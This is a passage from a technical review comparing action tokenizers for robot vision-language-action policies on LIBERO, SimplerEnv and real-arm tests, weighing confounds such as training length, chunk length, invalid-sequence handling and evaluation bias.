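The amount of training differed much more. ActionCodec trained each policy for 30,000 steps with 128 examples per step. LIBERO's four suites contain 2,000 demonstrations with a median length of about 140 time steps, so each policy made roughly 14 passes over the data. VLA-0 made at least 64 passes. When Ishitoya and colleagues retrained VLA-0 on newer backbones for eight passes, it scored about 76%. Short training could therefore account for nearly 20 of the missing 45 points, and the decimal format and the choice of backbone may account for much of the rest.

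ActionCodec reports that all its policies had stopped improving by 30,000 steps. But its learning rate was falling towards a tenth of its peak over the same period, which tends to flatten any learning curve. The peak rate, 20 times VLA-0's, may also have been too high for policies that write actions as text. The main reason to use text is to draw on what the backbone had already learned about digits, and large updates could erase that, though nobody has tested this.

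*ActionCodec* confusingly cites VLA-0 in its table row for bins, apparently because both divide the range into about 1,000 levels. But the bins in the table are single tokens, whereas VLA-0 writes ordinary digits, so the 53.4% is not a failed attempt to reproduce VLA-0's published 94.7%, which appears elsewhere in the same table.

The low score for bins in *ActionCodec* is poor evidence that bins can't work on LIBERO. Shirai and colleagues reached 89.5% with bins, even though they used slightly longer chunks of 10 steps, compared with eight in *ActionCodec*. A thousand bins give a policy fewer examples of each token than 256 do, and the backbones and training also differed, but the papers don't establish which of these differences matters.

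### FAST at 23% and at 93%

Much of this gap comes from comparing different tests. In their follow-up paper, Liu and colleagues say the LIBERO column in their small-model table covers only Long, the hardest of the four suites. The table below lists FAST's results on that suite alone.

| Policy using FAST | Long suite |
|---|---|
| Transformer with 5 million parameters, in Liu and colleagues | 23.0% |
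| π0-FAST without robot pretraining, in Goyal and colleagues | 48.0% |
| π0-FAST with robot pretraining, in *ActionCodec* | 60.2% |
| π0-FAST with robot pretraining, in Goyal and colleagues | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, in Lian and colleagues | 82.6% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B, in *ActionCodec* | 85.8% |
| G0.5, in Dong and colleagues | 91.2% |

The small transformer has about 1/400 as many parameters as the smallest of the VLMs, and no pretraining. Every method scored low in that set-up. Diffusion reached 36.6%, while other papers list 50.5% for a diffusion policy on the same suite. Size matters much less among pretrained models. With ActionCodec tokens, a VLM with 256 million parameters reached 92.3% on the four suites, and one nearly nine times as large reached 95.5%.

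Robot pretraining is evidently not necessary either, since SmolVLM2 had none and scored higher than both π0-FAST entries that had it. The two scores for the pretrained π0-FAST differ by 13 points, so a score copied from another paper can be as misleading as one from a new experiment.

Invalid sequences probably did more damage. Liu and colleagues rejected every FAST sequence that expanded to the wrong number of integers. ActionCodec padded or cut such sequences to the right length. It reports that without this repair, FAST policies had negligible success for most of their training. The same tokenizer can therefore look useless or competitive depending on how the software handles invalid sequences.

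Liu and colleagues' warning against padding applies when integers are missing early in the sequence. The repair probably worked because most mistakes were missing zeros near the end, which padding restores.

Chunk length matters for every format. Liu and colleagues used chunks of 32 steps, while the other comparisons in the table of LIBERO averages that state a length used 5 to 20. With bins on SmolVLM2, shortening chunks from 20 steps to 8 raised success from 3.5% to 53.4%, a larger effect than most changes of tokenizer. Longer chunks also lowered OAT's success on the Long suite, from 57.1% at 16 steps to 19.4% at 64, with eight tokens per chunk and the robot carrying out half of each chunk before predicting again.

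Liu and colleagues' MetaWorld result counts against redundancy as the main explanation for their rankings. MetaWorld has the highest control frequency of their four benchmarks, 80 Hz, so FAST should have its greatest advantage over bins there, but it scored 7.1% and bins scored 14.5%. Better compression doesn't help a small network that often fails to produce a valid sequence.

### The home team always wins

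In each of these four studies, the researchers' own tokenizer performed best. This can happen without any unfairness, because researchers publish a tokenizer when it beats the others in their set-up, and they have spent months making it work there.

The shared settings also tend to favor the method a team is proposing. Lian and colleagues gave every policy eight-step chunks, the length for which they designed ActionPiece, whereas FAST and ActionCodec were both built for one second of motion, or 20 steps by their count. ActionPiece also uses 16 tokens for those eight steps, while ActionCodec normally uses 16 for 20. The ActionCodec team compared its tokenizer, whose training data included LIBERO, with the released general-purpose version of FAST. Shirai and colleagues found that rebuilding FAST's vocabulary on other robot data raised its LIBERO score by nearly 7 points. The ActionCodec paper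 warns that its main table compares complete methods in their usual configurations, not formats under equal conditions.

Dong and colleagues found that changing one setting, the token rate, changed how OAT ranked against other action formats on LIBERO. With its official number of tokens, OAT scored 91.0%, below FAST. When they matched its token rate to ActionCodec2's, it scored 96.4%, above FAST, ActionCodec and BEAST. This 5.4-point gain is larger than the gap between FAST and ActionCodec in any of the three columns.

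For the same reason, a team's most informative figures are for tokenizers it had no stake in. Lian and colleagues, who developed neither FAST nor ActionCodec, found ActionCodec ahead of FAST by 1.6 points on LIBERO, compared with 4.9 in the original paper. On LIBERO-Plus, the two were nearly level, at 64.3% for FAST and 64.2% for ActionCodec. Dong and colleagues, who include developers of ActionCodec, also found a near tie with a different backbone, at 69.7% and 69.4%.

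### How much a LIBERO score can still separate

A full LIBERO test has 2,000 trials. At a success rate near 95%, chance in the trials gives each score a standard error of about half a percentage point, so two policies must differ by about 1.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. ActionPiece leads ActionCodec by only 1.1 points. The tables also give one score per format and don't show how much retraining the same policy would change it, so the real margin of error must be wider.

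LIBERO can still identify a format that fails badly, but it can't rank the good ones because their scores are within a few points of each other and depend so strongly on the number of tokens.

Harder tests spread the scores out, but the rankings differ between tests. The table compares five tokenizers on the G0.5 backbone, using the universal version of ActionCodec2 and the version of OAT with the matched token rate. For the last column, Dong and colleagues kept the simulator running at 20 Hz while the policy computed, and sent the arm a zero-motion command whenever the policy had no action ready.

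| Tokenizer | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | SimplerEnv | LIBERO in real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAST | 92.8% | 69.7% | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| X-Tokenizer | 88.8% | 52.9% | 83.3% | 60.6% |
| ActionCodec | 95.1% | 69.4% | 64.4% | 84.5% |
| OAT | 96.4% | 73.2% | 19.0% | 87.2% |
| ActionCodec2 | 96.7% | 74.8% | 91.9% | 91.0% |

Only ActionCodec2 does well in every test. OAT is second on LIBERO but last by a wide margin on SimplerEnv, where policies learn from real recordings at 5 Hz. FAST is second on SimplerEnv but last in the real-time test.

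The SimplerEnv column isn't conclusive about ActionCodec. G0.5 had learned to control robots with another tokenizer before Dong and colleagues replaced that tokenizer, and the model may adapt to some formats better than others. The ActionCodec team pretrained a different model with ActionCodec tokens on 15,000 hours of robot data, and that model reached 87.7% on SimplerEnv. However, it moved the robot through a continuous action expert, so the two results differ in more than how the models were pretrained.

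Formats that perform similarly after learning from demonstrations can also differ after reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns by trial and error and is rewarded for success. Dong and colleagues started policies at about 5% success on a version of LIBERO's Object suite with randomly placed objects. After reinforcement learning, ActionCodec reached 91% and most versions of ActionCodec2 about 93%, while FAST, X-Tokenizer and OAT with the matched token rate ended between 72 and 78%.

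### What real robots add

The real-time column suggests that decoding speed can matter a lot on a physical robot. FAST lost 57 points when the clock kept running. ActionCodec2 releases each action as soon as the policy has generated its tokens, and reached 91.0%. Holding back every action until the whole chunk was ready, with the same trained weights, lowered that to 73.1%.

Releasing actions one by one also lets the policy take in new measurements partway through a chunk. In a simulation where payloads, joints and surfaces varied at random, ActionCodec2 succeeded 79.0% of the time when it received the robot's measured state after each action, and 64.7% when it received the state only at the start of a chunk. Both versions had further training with reinforcement learning.

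Dong and colleagues then trained policies on DROID and ran them on a real Franka arm, in scenes absent from the training data. The tasks included putting away snacks and unfolding a towel. Over 50 trials per policy, the universal ActionCodec2 completed 73.9% of the required steps, compared with 52.8% for X-Tokenizer and 50.8% for FAST. ActionCodec2 also responded faster, in about 50 milliseconds, compared with 467 for X-Tokenizer and 607 for FAST. The trials therefore compare whole systems and can't separate the format's effect on learning from the effect of speed.

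*ActionCodec* reports that a real xArm picked up toy vegetables with 82.5% success using the paper's tokenizer, compared with 75.0% for π0 and 72.5% for π0-FAST. When the tokenizer was trained only on recordings from that arm, success was 74.1%, between the two baselines. The lead on that task therefore came from the tokenizer's additional training data from other robots.
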